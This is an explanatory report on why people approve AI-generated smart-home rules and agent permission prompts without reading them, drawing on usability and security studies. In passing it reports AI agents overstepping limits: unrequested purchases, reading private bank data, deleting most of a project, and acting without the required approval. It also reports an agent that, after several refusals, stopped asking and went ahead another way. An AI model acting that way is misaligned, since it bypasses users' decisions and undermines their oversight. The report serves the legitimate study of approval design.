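| Google Home, "Help me create" | An overview, then editable starters, conditions and actions | The user taps "Save" and can switch the automation on or off |
| Alexa+, by voice | The routine, once it exists | Alexa saves the routine and notifies the user |
| Apple Shortcuts, "Describe a Shortcut" | An outline of the actions | The app adds the shortcut automatically, and the user can test or change it |
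| Microsoft Power Automate with Copilot | A suggested trigger and actions | The user checks the connections and selects "Create flow" |

Microsoft's *Create and modify cloud flows by using Copilot in Power Automate* describes the last step in Power Automate. A workflow's connections link it to the accounts and services it uses, so checking them covers part of what an "Affects" line would show.

Saving a rule often activates it too. Android Central's *I build helpful smart home automations with this Nest feature* describes tapping "Save" to activate an automation built by hand in Google Home. Online Tech Tips' *How to Create Alexa Routines to Automate Your Smart Home* describes a routine built by the user in the Alexa app as live once it is saved. If voice-made routines work the same way, a faulty one could run before its owner has looked at it, which hardly matters if it plays music at 7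 a.m. but could matter if it controls a lock.

Apple has separated these decisions more clearly. Apple's *Enable or disable a personal automation in Shortcuts on iPhone or iPad*, which covers the app before iOS 27, describes one switch for enabling an automation and another called "Ask Before Running". Turning off the second switch requires an extra tap on "Don't Ask", so the riskier choice takes slightly more effort.

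Some products also reduce assumptions by asking the user questions. 9to5Mac reports that Apple's new feature asks the user when it needs more information. An answer to "Whose phones should this rule follow?" would fix the main fault in the heating-and-door rule before the review screen appeared.

Test buttons are less useful than they look. Both Apple's and Amazon's apps have a play button, and in the Alexa app it runs the routine without waiting for the trigger. If Anna tested the heating-and-door rule this way, she would see the thermostat drop and hear the lock turn, so the test would seem to succeed. But the rule's main fault is in the trigger, which the test skips. The test would also lock the real door, possibly with Ben outside.

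Of these procedures, as documented, Google's gives the user the best chance of noticing Anna's phone, because the starter has its own entry that the user can edit before saving. Google's instructions do not include a step that compares the draft with the request or lists the software's assumptions, so the user has to notice any mismatches or assumptions unaided.

### Does a longer screen get less attention?

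People may not read the fuller screen. They could skip past a list of nine lines, just as Android users skipped past the permissions when installing a coupon app. If they do, the poor screen would waste less of their time.

Hossain and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this objection. Participants spent longer on the screens with more information and approved fewer forbidden requests. The median decision took about 22 seconds longer with the chronological history than with the short description. Organising the same facts cut that difference by about five seconds, without increasing approvals of forbidden requests.

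But the longer screens were more tiring. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants gave the short description an average of 27 and the two fullest screens 43 and 44. They made only 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes and knew that reviewing was their task. A person setting up a home after work may be less patient.

Frequent reviews should therefore be shorter than rare ones. Gordon and colleagues argue that frequent checks need to be light, while occasional checks at important points can contain more. Most households probably add rules only now and then, so half a minute is a reasonable time to spend reviewing a rule that will control the front door for years. The same screen would be too long if an agent showed it before every email.

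Length also matters less if the important lines come first. For the heating-and-door rule, the top of the screen could read:

> You asked for this "when everyone has gone out". It will run when **Anna's phone** leaves, even if Ben is at home. The heating will stay at 15 °C until someone changes it.
>
> **[ Turn on ]**  **[ Change ]**  **[ Don't create ]**

The remaining lines can follow underneath or open with a tap. Anything likely to make a person refuse the rule should stay in view, because few people will open a section called "Details" unless they suspect a problem. The software can also leave out lines that would be empty. A rule that turns on a porch light at sunset may need only the request, the three parts of the rule and the buttons. A rule that locks doors, spends money or sends messages to other people needs the full list.

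## Why do people approve without reading, and what makes them look?

A person can tap "Turn on" without reading any of the review screen, however good it is. This reflexive confirmation, approving a rule out of habit without examining it, has at least three causes, which need different remedies.

One reason people approve without reading is habituation. By the time Anna confirms the heating-and-door rule, she may have confirmed forty others on screens that looked alike, and she no longer notices that there is something to read. Another reason is trust. The other forty rules worked, so she expects this one to work too, and even if she glances at "Anna's phone" she isn't looking for a mistake. Or she may have sensibly judged that fixing the occasional bad rule will take less time than reading them all.

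Forty good rules in a row would encourage all three, so they are hard to separate in practice. But each would lead to different behaviour. If Anna has stopped noticing the screen, a new look should bring her attention back. If she trusts the software too much, she should start reading after a rule has visibly failed. If she is weighing up her time, she will read when more is at stake or when reading gets quicker, and a new look will make no difference.

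### When reading does not pay

Suppose that reading a review screen takes 30 seconds, 2% of generated rules are faulty, a reader catches half of the faults, and a fault that gets through costs 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds. The average saving from reading one screen is then:

0.02 × 0.5 × 1,200 seconds = 12 seconds

Anna would spend 30 seconds reading to save an average of 12, so she is better off not reading. But a mistake in a rule recurs. If it happens ten times before anyone notices, and each occurrence wastes 20 minutes, reading saves an average of 120 seconds, more than the 30 she spends. Reading saves time overall once a typical mistake happens three times.

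The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the decision depends on.

| Situation | Faulty rules | Faults a reader catches | Total cost of a fault | Average saving from reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices at once | 2% | Half | 20 minutes | 12 seconds |
| The fault recurs ten times | 2% | Half | 200 minutes | 120 seconds |
| It recurs ten times, but the software is better | 0.2% | Half | 200 minutes | 12 seconds |
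| It recurs ten times, and the text hides it | 2% | None | 200 minutes | 0 seconds |

In the row with better software, the software makes a tenth as many mistakes, so reading is again not worth the effort. One rule in 500 is still faulty, though, and does as much damage as before. Users can therefore be reasonable to trust a system that is usually right and still approve the remaining faulty rules.

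Anna's calculation may also leave out Ben's time. She is the one who would spend 30 seconds reading the screen, but he is the one who spends an hour in the garden without a key, so skipping the screen can make sense for her and still be bad for the household. She also doesn't know that 2% of rules are faulty. She can judge the software only by the faults she notices, and she may never notice a rule that wastes a little gas every day.

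Knowing more about the risk doesn't necessarily make people read. In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues point out that even experts dismiss warnings they understand, because they find them unimportant.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

The largest recent test of reflexive confirmation comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

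Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and about 86% approved it.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a decline, but so would tiredness or growing trust in the agent. Differences between people could contribute too, because testers who quickly approve everything get through more prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

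Roughly five in six testers approved the command before they had seen many prompts in that session, so repetition within the session can't be the main explanation. They may have brought the habit from other software, or trusted the agent from the start. They may also have reasoned that they had nothing to lose in the test environment, in which case, by the calculation above, they had nothing to gain by reading.

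For that reason, 13.6% may be too low for people who are protecting their own files. The figure also comes from people who test software for a living, and they were reading single commands, which are harder to understand than a sentence about a thermostat. Anthropic published it to justify a change to its product, which now replaces most prompts with an automatic check by default, so a low figure for human review helped its case.

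Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates are weak evidence that people approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. The planted command is better evidence because everyone should have refused it.

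### Why people refuse plans more often

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do. The rejections may be partly because people read when there is something worth reading. A plan comes up far less often than a permission prompt and affects many later actions, so a minute spent reading it has more effect. It also appears before the work has started, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work that the user wants finished.

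But we can't conclude from the 39% that people are better at catching bad plans than bad commands. A user who likes most of a plan may reject it to get one step changed. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, since a long plan can differ from what the user wanted in more ways. Anthropic does not break the 39% down by reason, and its testers faced a dangerous command, not a dangerous plan.

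The review screen for a generated rule is more like a plan than a permission prompt. Most people see one only occasionally, it uses everyday language, and the rule may run for years. There is therefore some reason to expect people to pay more attention than one would infer from the 97%. If many refused plans are requests for revision, that is another reason to offer a "Change" button.

### What happens outside the laboratory

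Reports of real accidents show two ways that review fails before anybody can read carefully. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from lost documents to leaked passwords. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, and the others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, which programmers call "YOLO" ("you only live once") mode. Zhong and colleagues explain that such users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts would take over half an hour.

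In 31 reports, the prompt did not contain the information the user needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Reading that line carefully would not tell the user what the code does, as in the last row of the table above. A home app would have the same problem if its review screen listed "Run Away Mode" without explaining what Away Mode does.

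These counts don't measure how often review fails, because people publish reports when something has gone wrong, not when they have read a prompt and pressed "No". An AI agent also did much of the labelling, which the researchers then checked. The reports are more useful for showing how people end up not reviewing at all.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

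Their answers show signs of all three causes. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests, which could equally be habituation or trust. Trust is clearer among the 31.8% who watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Other answers suggest that people weigh whether checking is worth the time. About three quarters (76.6%) check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

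People probably overstate their care in such surveys, as Felt and colleagues found with Android permissions. In this survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but far fewer said they read the requests carefully. The respondents were also professionals who use agents at work, and they may see far more requests than a householder does.

One interviewee's experience suggests another reason people approve without reading. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. If a refusal may not stop the agent, reading a request is worth even less than the calculation implies. A home app can avoid this problem by making "Don't create" final.

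Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a preference. If Anna accepts twenty suggested rules without reading them, an app that learns from her behaviour might treat this as evidence that she wants the next one too, although it has only recorded that she tapped twenty times.

### Habits learned on other screens

The testers who approved a dangerous command early in a session may have learned to do so elsewhere. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Fewer people consented when the dialog asked politely or when its buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary.

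Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of licence agreements have taught people to accept anything that looks like one. If so, someone can approve a review screen out of habit the first time they see it. A home app would encourage this by putting the rule in a grey scrolling box above an "I agree" button.

But people do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tracked over 25 million security warnings using anonymised reports from Chrome and Firefox. People usually turned back when the browser warned that a website spreads harmful software, going ahead in 7.2% of cases in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome.

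Users were much more willing to dismiss warnings that the browser could not verify a website's identity than warnings about harmful software. They dismissed 33.0% of the identity warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. These warnings are often false alarms, because a badly configured website can trigger them even when there is no attacker, whereas warnings about harmful software are almost always right. So people seem to pay attention to a type of warning roughly in proportion to how often it has been right.

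The gap between the browsers is harder to interpret because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a website, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. The repetition may have made Chrome users less attentive. It also adds to Chrome's count, because a person who keeps returning to the same website dismisses a warning each time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. The same behaviour gives a dismissal rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

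People have less reason to hesitate when reviewing a rule than when they see a browser warning, because they have just asked for the rule and the screen is offering it to them. A browser warning interrupts people to tell them about a danger they did not expect, and turning back is the recommended choice.

### Making people look at the key words

If people have stopped noticing a screen, the obvious remedy is to change how it looks or make them do something with the important text. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) compared several such designs. They paid people recruited online to try three games. The third appeared to need new software, and a dialog that looked like part of Windows asked for permission to install it. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. 2,277 people reached the dialog, and each saw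 only one design.

A separate experiment tested whether the designs still worked after repetition. Participants dismissed the same dialog as many times as they could during a five-minute task. At first, a line in the dialog showed only how many they had dismissed. The line then changed to an instruction to click "No", and the researchers recorded who followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

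| Design | Installed the fake program | Installed the genuine program | Noticed the changed line at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Key text in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Mouse swipe across the key text | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Key text retyped by the user | 32% | 60% | 73% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the fake program almost as often as the genuine one, so the publisher's name made hardly any difference to them. Every other design in the table reduced installations of the fake much more than those of the genuine program. A small pop-up that only asked people to look at the publisher's name was less effective, and 55% still installed the fake.

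The remedies differ in the last column. Bright colours worked well the first time people saw them, but after many repetitions they worked no better than the ordinary dialog. Designs that delayed people or made them interact with the text kept much of their effect.

Changing a screen's appearance may hold people's attention for longer if the appearance keeps changing. Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues tested this in their 2018 paper *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Using brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week, they found that attention to repeated warnings declined and partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people also heeded the warnings less over time. The decline was much smaller when the warnings varied in appearance. A new layout adds little work for users because it takes no extra clicks, but a screen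 that keeps rearranging itself may be harder to read for someone who wants to check it.

Retyping took people longer than any other design, with swiping second, and the delay applies to correct rules as well as faulty ones. It also requires the software to identify the important words. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues chose an installation dialog partly because only one line in it could reveal the fraud. In the heating-and-door rule, making Anna retype "15 °C" would take her attention away from the trigger, where the main fault is.

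People can also pay attention to a detail and still misjudge it. Of the 31 people who retyped the false name and installed the program anyway, 23 could later pick "Miicr0s0ft" out of a list, so they had read it before going ahead. In earlier trials, people who noticed the misspelling and still installed the program often explained that their antivirus software would protect them. Highlighting the name does not correct that sort of trust. Anna might likewise read "Anna's phone" and assume that the app must somehow take Ben into account.

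### Making people wait

A delay is easier to build than a retyping box because the software only has to keep the button inactive for a while. In the table above, a five-second delay combined with a moving highlight worked about as well as retyping on people new to it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues then tried the combination with delays of five and ten seconds on a request for file access.

| Design | Granted access to every file | Granted a harmless request |
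|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 41 of 81 (51%) | 47 of 82 (57%) |
| Highlight and 5-second delay | 10 of 37 (27%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Highlight and 10-second delay | 7 of 37 (19%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |

The ten-second wait did best in the first column, but people given that wait turned down the harmless request nearly as often as the dangerous one. The longer wait seems to have put them off both requests, when a review should help them tell the two apart. The groups were also small, and these people only wanted to try a game. Someone who wants their heating rule would probably wait the ten seconds, perhaps while looking at something else.

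### Asking for a decision first

A delay gives people time to think, but it doesn't give them a reason to. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to supply a reason in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their experiment, 199 participants made decisions with help from an AI. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than those who were just given the suggestion and an explanation.

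People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy mental effort, who may need the help least.

A home app could borrow the idea by asking about a situation before it shows the draft, such as "You go out and Ben is still at home. Should the door lock?" If Anna answers no, the software can run the draft on that situation, find that the door would lock, and point out the conflict. This would expose the fault even if she never read the review screen. Answering would take her only a few seconds, and there would be no familiar "OK" button to tap out of habit.

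This goes beyond what Buçinca and colleagues tested, since their participants were not approving rules. Like test cases, the questions can reveal faults only in situations that somebody thought to include. If the right answer is nearly always "no", people will learn to answer "no", so the app would have to mix in questions with a different answer.

People who are made to engage with a text can still miss what is wrong with it. Virk and Liu's participants missed many flaws even after restating the AI's method in their own words. A question about one concrete situation is easier to answer, because Anna only has to know what she wants and the software does the comparing.

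The form of a choice can also push people towards an answer. *(Un)informed Consent*, a 2019 paper, reports field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. The experiments tested notices asking for permission to use cookies, small files that can track people online. Visitors accepted more often when offered a simple yes or no than when they could choose among separate purposes. An app that splits approval into parts, with one tick for the heating and one for the lock, might therefore get fewer automatic approvals. But cookie choices have no right answer, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't show that people chose better.

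### Making reading cheaper

If Anna skips the screen because reading it takes more time than it saves, the direct remedy is to make reading quicker. Suppose a better layout lets her find the important line in 10 seconds instead of 30, and she still catches half of the faults. Reading then saves 12 seconds for every 10 she spends, so it is worthwhile even when somebody would have noticed the fault at once.

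Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies with 731 people in total, participants looked for the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They put in effort when it was worthwhile, so whether they relied on the AI too much depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn. An explanation reduced overreliance when it made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

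This remedy suits a maze particularly well, because anyone who traces the suggested route will see where it hits a wall. A mistake in a rule isn't visible in this way, so a home app has to explicitly show how the rule would affect Ben.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that showing people green ticks made checking somewhat faster, but people accepted just as many wrong answers and felt surer about them. Saving time is useful only if people can still spot the fault in the part they read.

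### Does friction become routine too?

An obvious objection to any design that slows people down is that they will get used to it and confirm as reflexively as before, but more slowly.

The objection is largely right about extra clicks. Firefox required three clicks to get past a warning about a website's identity, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks explains why Firefox users went ahead less often than Chrome users. For warnings about harmful software, Chrome required an extra click, yet its users went ahead more often. An "Are you sure?" box after "Turn on" would probably achieve little, because the right response is always the same and the user can give it without reading.

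Retyping resists habit better because what people type changes with the text, and they can't type "Anna's phone" without at least briefly seeing the words. The figure of 73% after repetition supports this, but it comes from one short session with a dialog that had no consequences. The phone warning experiment lasted three weeks, and people heeded even the varied warnings somewhat less over time. Neither experiment shows what happens after a year.

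People can also turn friction off altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In one incident collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. If a check annoys people so much that they turn it off, they can end up worse off than with a milder check they would have kept. One way to avoid this is to ask less often and let standing rules or automatic checks settle routine cases.

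The same arithmetic can help decide where to add friction to the approvals that remain. Suppose retyping a phrase takes 15 seconds and raises the share of faults that people catch from half to three quarters. If 2% of rules are faulty, people will catch one more fault in every 200 rules, in exchange for 50 minutes of typing. That much typing is worthwhile for rules that can lock somebody out in January or hide a bank's fraud alerts, but not for rules that control porch lights.

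## Is it better to approve a rule once or each action as it comes?

Anna can approve the heating-and-door rule once, or have the app request her approval each time it is about to act. Approving it once spares her the later requests, but she has to foresee the situations in which the rule will run. With runtime approval, she only has to decide whether the door should lock now, for example at 8:10 on Tuesday, when Ben is in the kitchen.

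The drawback of runtime approval is repetition. If Anna leaves home ten times a week, she will answer about 500 requests a year, nearly all with "yes", and will probably soon stop reading them. Runtime approval also works only if the person can answer and knows the facts. Anna may be on her bicycle when the request arrives, and she can't see who is in the garden.

Some AI agents offer a third option, in which a model reviews each action, lets some through and asks the user about others. The user gets fewer requests and doesn't have to predict anything, but has to trust the model to pick the right actions to ask about.

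### An experiment with all three options

Yan compared these options in an August 2026 experiment with a preregistered analysis plan. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans.

The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the agent tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read recent bank transactions and permanently delete an old timesheet.

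One group allowed or denied each action individually. In another, a model had sorted the actions in advance, so eight ran automatically and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

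| | Approved every action | Model asked about some | Set four standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model group, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Completion of the necessary actions remained high in all three groups.

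Standing rules cut the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time, because setting the rules took about 30 seconds, which used up much of the saving. Yan expects the benefit to grow over a longer period, since people set the rules once and avoid requests every day. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so their sense of control did not reflect how much overreach they had stopped.

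Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Of the people who reviewed every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. But the pattern holds when that call is excluded. People approved 32% of the remaining overreach when they reviewed every action, and 61% of the remaining overreach they were asked about when they had set rules.

Yan worked alone, without an institution, and the study had no formal ethics review. Participants had no money or data of their own at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, but later put all new recruits in the standing-rules group to increase its size. Among the 94 people recruited before that change, the gap between setting standing rules and reviewing every action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits don't explain the gap, but only 16 of those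 94 had set standing rules.

The participants' rules were also broader than the ones a home app generates. Participants chose an answer for a whole category of actions, whereas Anna would approve a specific trigger and specific actions. She has fewer future cases to imagine, so a firm decision should be easier for her.

### How "ask" postpones the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule settles only who will decide and when, though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". "Ask" rules sent 199 attempts at overreach back to participants, who approved 133 (66.8%). "Allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, and "never" rules blocked 31.

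People had good reason to avoid a firm answer on the four categories. Choosing "never" for all of them would have blocked six of the 11 necessary actions, including the airport ride, while choosing "allow" for all of them would have let through all seven cases of overreach.

Still, broad categories can't be the whole explanation. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They could not have known in advance that every attempt would be overreach. Before the task, participants had judged two examples from each category. In 22 cases a participant had answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, but only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule, while ten led to "ask".

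Before the task, people answered "never" to some kinds of overreach, but when "ask" rules later sent them 56 requests of those kinds, they approved 24. They may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but a "never" rule would have blocked all 24.

Yan suggests that before people choose "ask", an interface should show them which actions they will be asked to approve and how often. It could also propose narrower rules. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, it could offer to allow those messages and still ask about new recipients.

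### Why did people with standing rules approve more?

The experiment was not designed to answer this question, but its published counts allow a rough test of several explanations.

The comparison could be misleading because people who object strongly to an action may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer requests. Counting every attempt avoids this problem. In the standing-rules group, 148 of 245 attempts at overreach (60%) went ahead, compared with 40% among people who reviewed everything. So selection may explain part of the 67%, but not the gap in overreach between the groups.

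Fatigue is also a poor explanation. People with standing rules answered far fewer requests than people who reviewed every action, and about as many as people in the model group. They don't seem to have hurried, since they spent about nine seconds on each request, compared with about eight in the group that reviewed every action, although the mix of actions differed.

When Yan adjusted for the answers participants had given before the task, the difference in approvals between the standing-rules group and the model group fell only slightly, from 20.6 to 19.5 percentage points. This suggests that the difference did not arise mainly because the standing-rules group happened to contain more permissive people.

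The requests may also have meant different things to different groups. Participants in the model group knew that the agent would ask when it was unsure, so a request was a small warning. Someone with an "ask" rule may have seen a request as a sign that the rule was working and already protecting them. This is plausible, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. A warning also can't explain why people who received a request for every action refused more often.

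### What current agents let people choose

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial products often made users choose between frequent permission requests and automatic review that they could barely see or control.

When Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. They could not set permissions at all in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but it once created an email draft under this setting without requesting approval. A user could reasonably expect that label to mean a request every time.

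The academic proposals have different gaps. Michael and Roesner assessed whether systems take little effort to set up, define permissions precisely, and enforce them predictably. None of the 21 systems fully met all three criteria, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The survey covers a fast-changing field at one point in time, and the commercial products' internal workings are not public.

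*AC4A* (2026) proposes a system similar to the generated rules in a home app. A user can type a request for access to July's calendar, and the software drafts a formal permission for the user to review and edit before adding it. If two permissions cover the same dates, though, removing one may leave the access in place, and the user has to notice this.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found a similar trade-off between effort and protection in 21 agent products. Fifteen asked users to approve actions at runtime, 14 let them write policies, and 16 let them set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open. Runtime approval offers strong protection in principle but requires the most attention from users. Boundaries require less, but they tend to widen as users click "always allow", and few products help users narrow them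 again.

Wang and colleagues argue that even a better model can't replace the user, because it still couldn't know a preference that nobody had expressed. In Yan's experiment, for example, the model correctly left the decision about a lounge pass to participants because nobody had asked for one, and 17 of 44 then bought it.

As a remedy, they propose risk-adaptive approval, where the software lets low-risk actions run and asks about high-risk ones. In one controlled test they cite, such a system stopped every targeted attack while losing 2% of its usefulness. They reported that no product had adopted the approach by April 2026.

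### Automatic review as the default

Anthropic has since adopted a related approach in its coding tool. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that it became the default for individual and team subscriptions on August 14. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its Claude apps the next week, on similar plans, which would bring automatic review to many people who have never written code.

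In this mode, a second model checks actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

One reason for the change to automatic review is that the alternatives work badly. In the tester study, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. Standing rules also gave little protection. Anthropic found that about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Automatic review ignores the broadest rules.

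Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. In an outside firm's test of automatic review, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against the newest Claude models.

These figures come from the company or from firms it hired, and the comparison of real sessions was not randomised. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends for sensitive tasks. The tester study planted only dangerous commands, so it can't show how many harmless ones the check would have blocked. In another set of tests, the improved check still missed 7% of attacks built to defeat it. Anthropic acknowledges that risk remains and advises people to review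 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Almost nobody would want a command that wipes their disk, so it is also an easier case than a lounge pass. The figures therefore support automatic review more strongly for plainly dangerous actions than for actions that one person would welcome and another would refuse.

Users can combine automatic review with their own rules. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action still blocks it, and an explicit "ask" rule still prompts the user for approval. Someone could forbid deletion, require approval for payments and leave the rest to the model. Anthropic's browser extension gives ordinary users a simpler choice between approving each action, automatic review and no review.

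A home app may not need a model to review each action. Before locking the door, ordinary software can check whether any registered phone is still at home, which is the condition missing from Anna's rule.

### When is the best moment to ask?

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause during a long task so the user can look for mistakes. If each step has probability *p* of being right, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *pⁿ*. In their shopping task, *p* was 0.875 and there were eight steps, so the agent had about a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake.

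Suppose an agent goes wrong at the second of eight steps, and each step takes 20 seconds. A user who checks only at the end has to wait 140 seconds while the agent redoes seven steps. If the user had checked after the fourth step, the agent would have had to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. An extra check is worthwhile if the time it is likely to save exceeds the time it takes. Zhou and colleagues' program compares the possible schedules of checks, using the accuracy of each step and the time needed to check the work, find mistakes and redo steps.

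Forty-eight people from a university community, most of whom used language models at least weekly, tested the schedules by supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way reduced the average time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early, but made the task slightly longer when it came late.

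The results apply only loosely to home rules, because an agent can redo a shopping list but some mistakes at home, such as leaving Ben outside overnight, can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues counted only time, but they suggest exploring compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

The advantage of early checks suggests a compromise for standing rules. A mistake in a rule can affect every later run, so the app could ask Anna on the first few mornings and then stop. If the door is about to lock with Ben inside, she will probably find out on the first day. But a few ordinary mornings won't show her what happens when her father is visiting.

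### Dividing actions by harm, reversibility and frequency

If a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, the user can approve the rule once. If a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and the action is rare, asking the user to approve it each time is worth the interruption.

Frequent actions that could do serious harm are the hardest to handle. At eight seconds each, Anna's 500 requests would take just over an hour a year, which she might accept to keep the door secure. But she would probably start answering by habit long before the one request that mattered. For such actions, it is better to narrow the rule, make the action easier to cancel, and ask only when something is unusual.

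No study has tested this division on home rules, but it gives different answers for the two actions in Anna's rule.

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can someone reverse it? | Frequency | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the heating to 15 °C | Usually a cold room | Yes, at the thermostat | Daily | Approve once |
| Lock the door when all registered phones are away | A visitor without a key is locked out | Only with a key or the app | Daily | Approve once, with a warning before it locks |
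| Lock the door when Ben's phone has no signal | Ben is locked out | Only with a key or the app | Rare | Ask each time |

The answers depend on the household and the season. If a baby or a frail grandparent might be at home, 15 °C is more than a minor inconvenience, so the heating needs more care too. Being locked out is more serious in January than in July.

The warning in the second row adapts Yan's suggestion of a short countdown before reversible actions, with a chance to cancel. For a lock, the countdown should sound at the door as well as on Anna's phone, so that her father can hear it from the garden and come inside. A silent request would have reached only Anna, who had already left.

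The request in the third row also needs a default outcome in case nobody answers. Leaving the door unlocked risks a burglary, but locking it could shut Ben out. Anna and Ben should choose the default when they approve the rule, because the request may come when neither of them is looking at a phone.

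## What should protect the user after approval?

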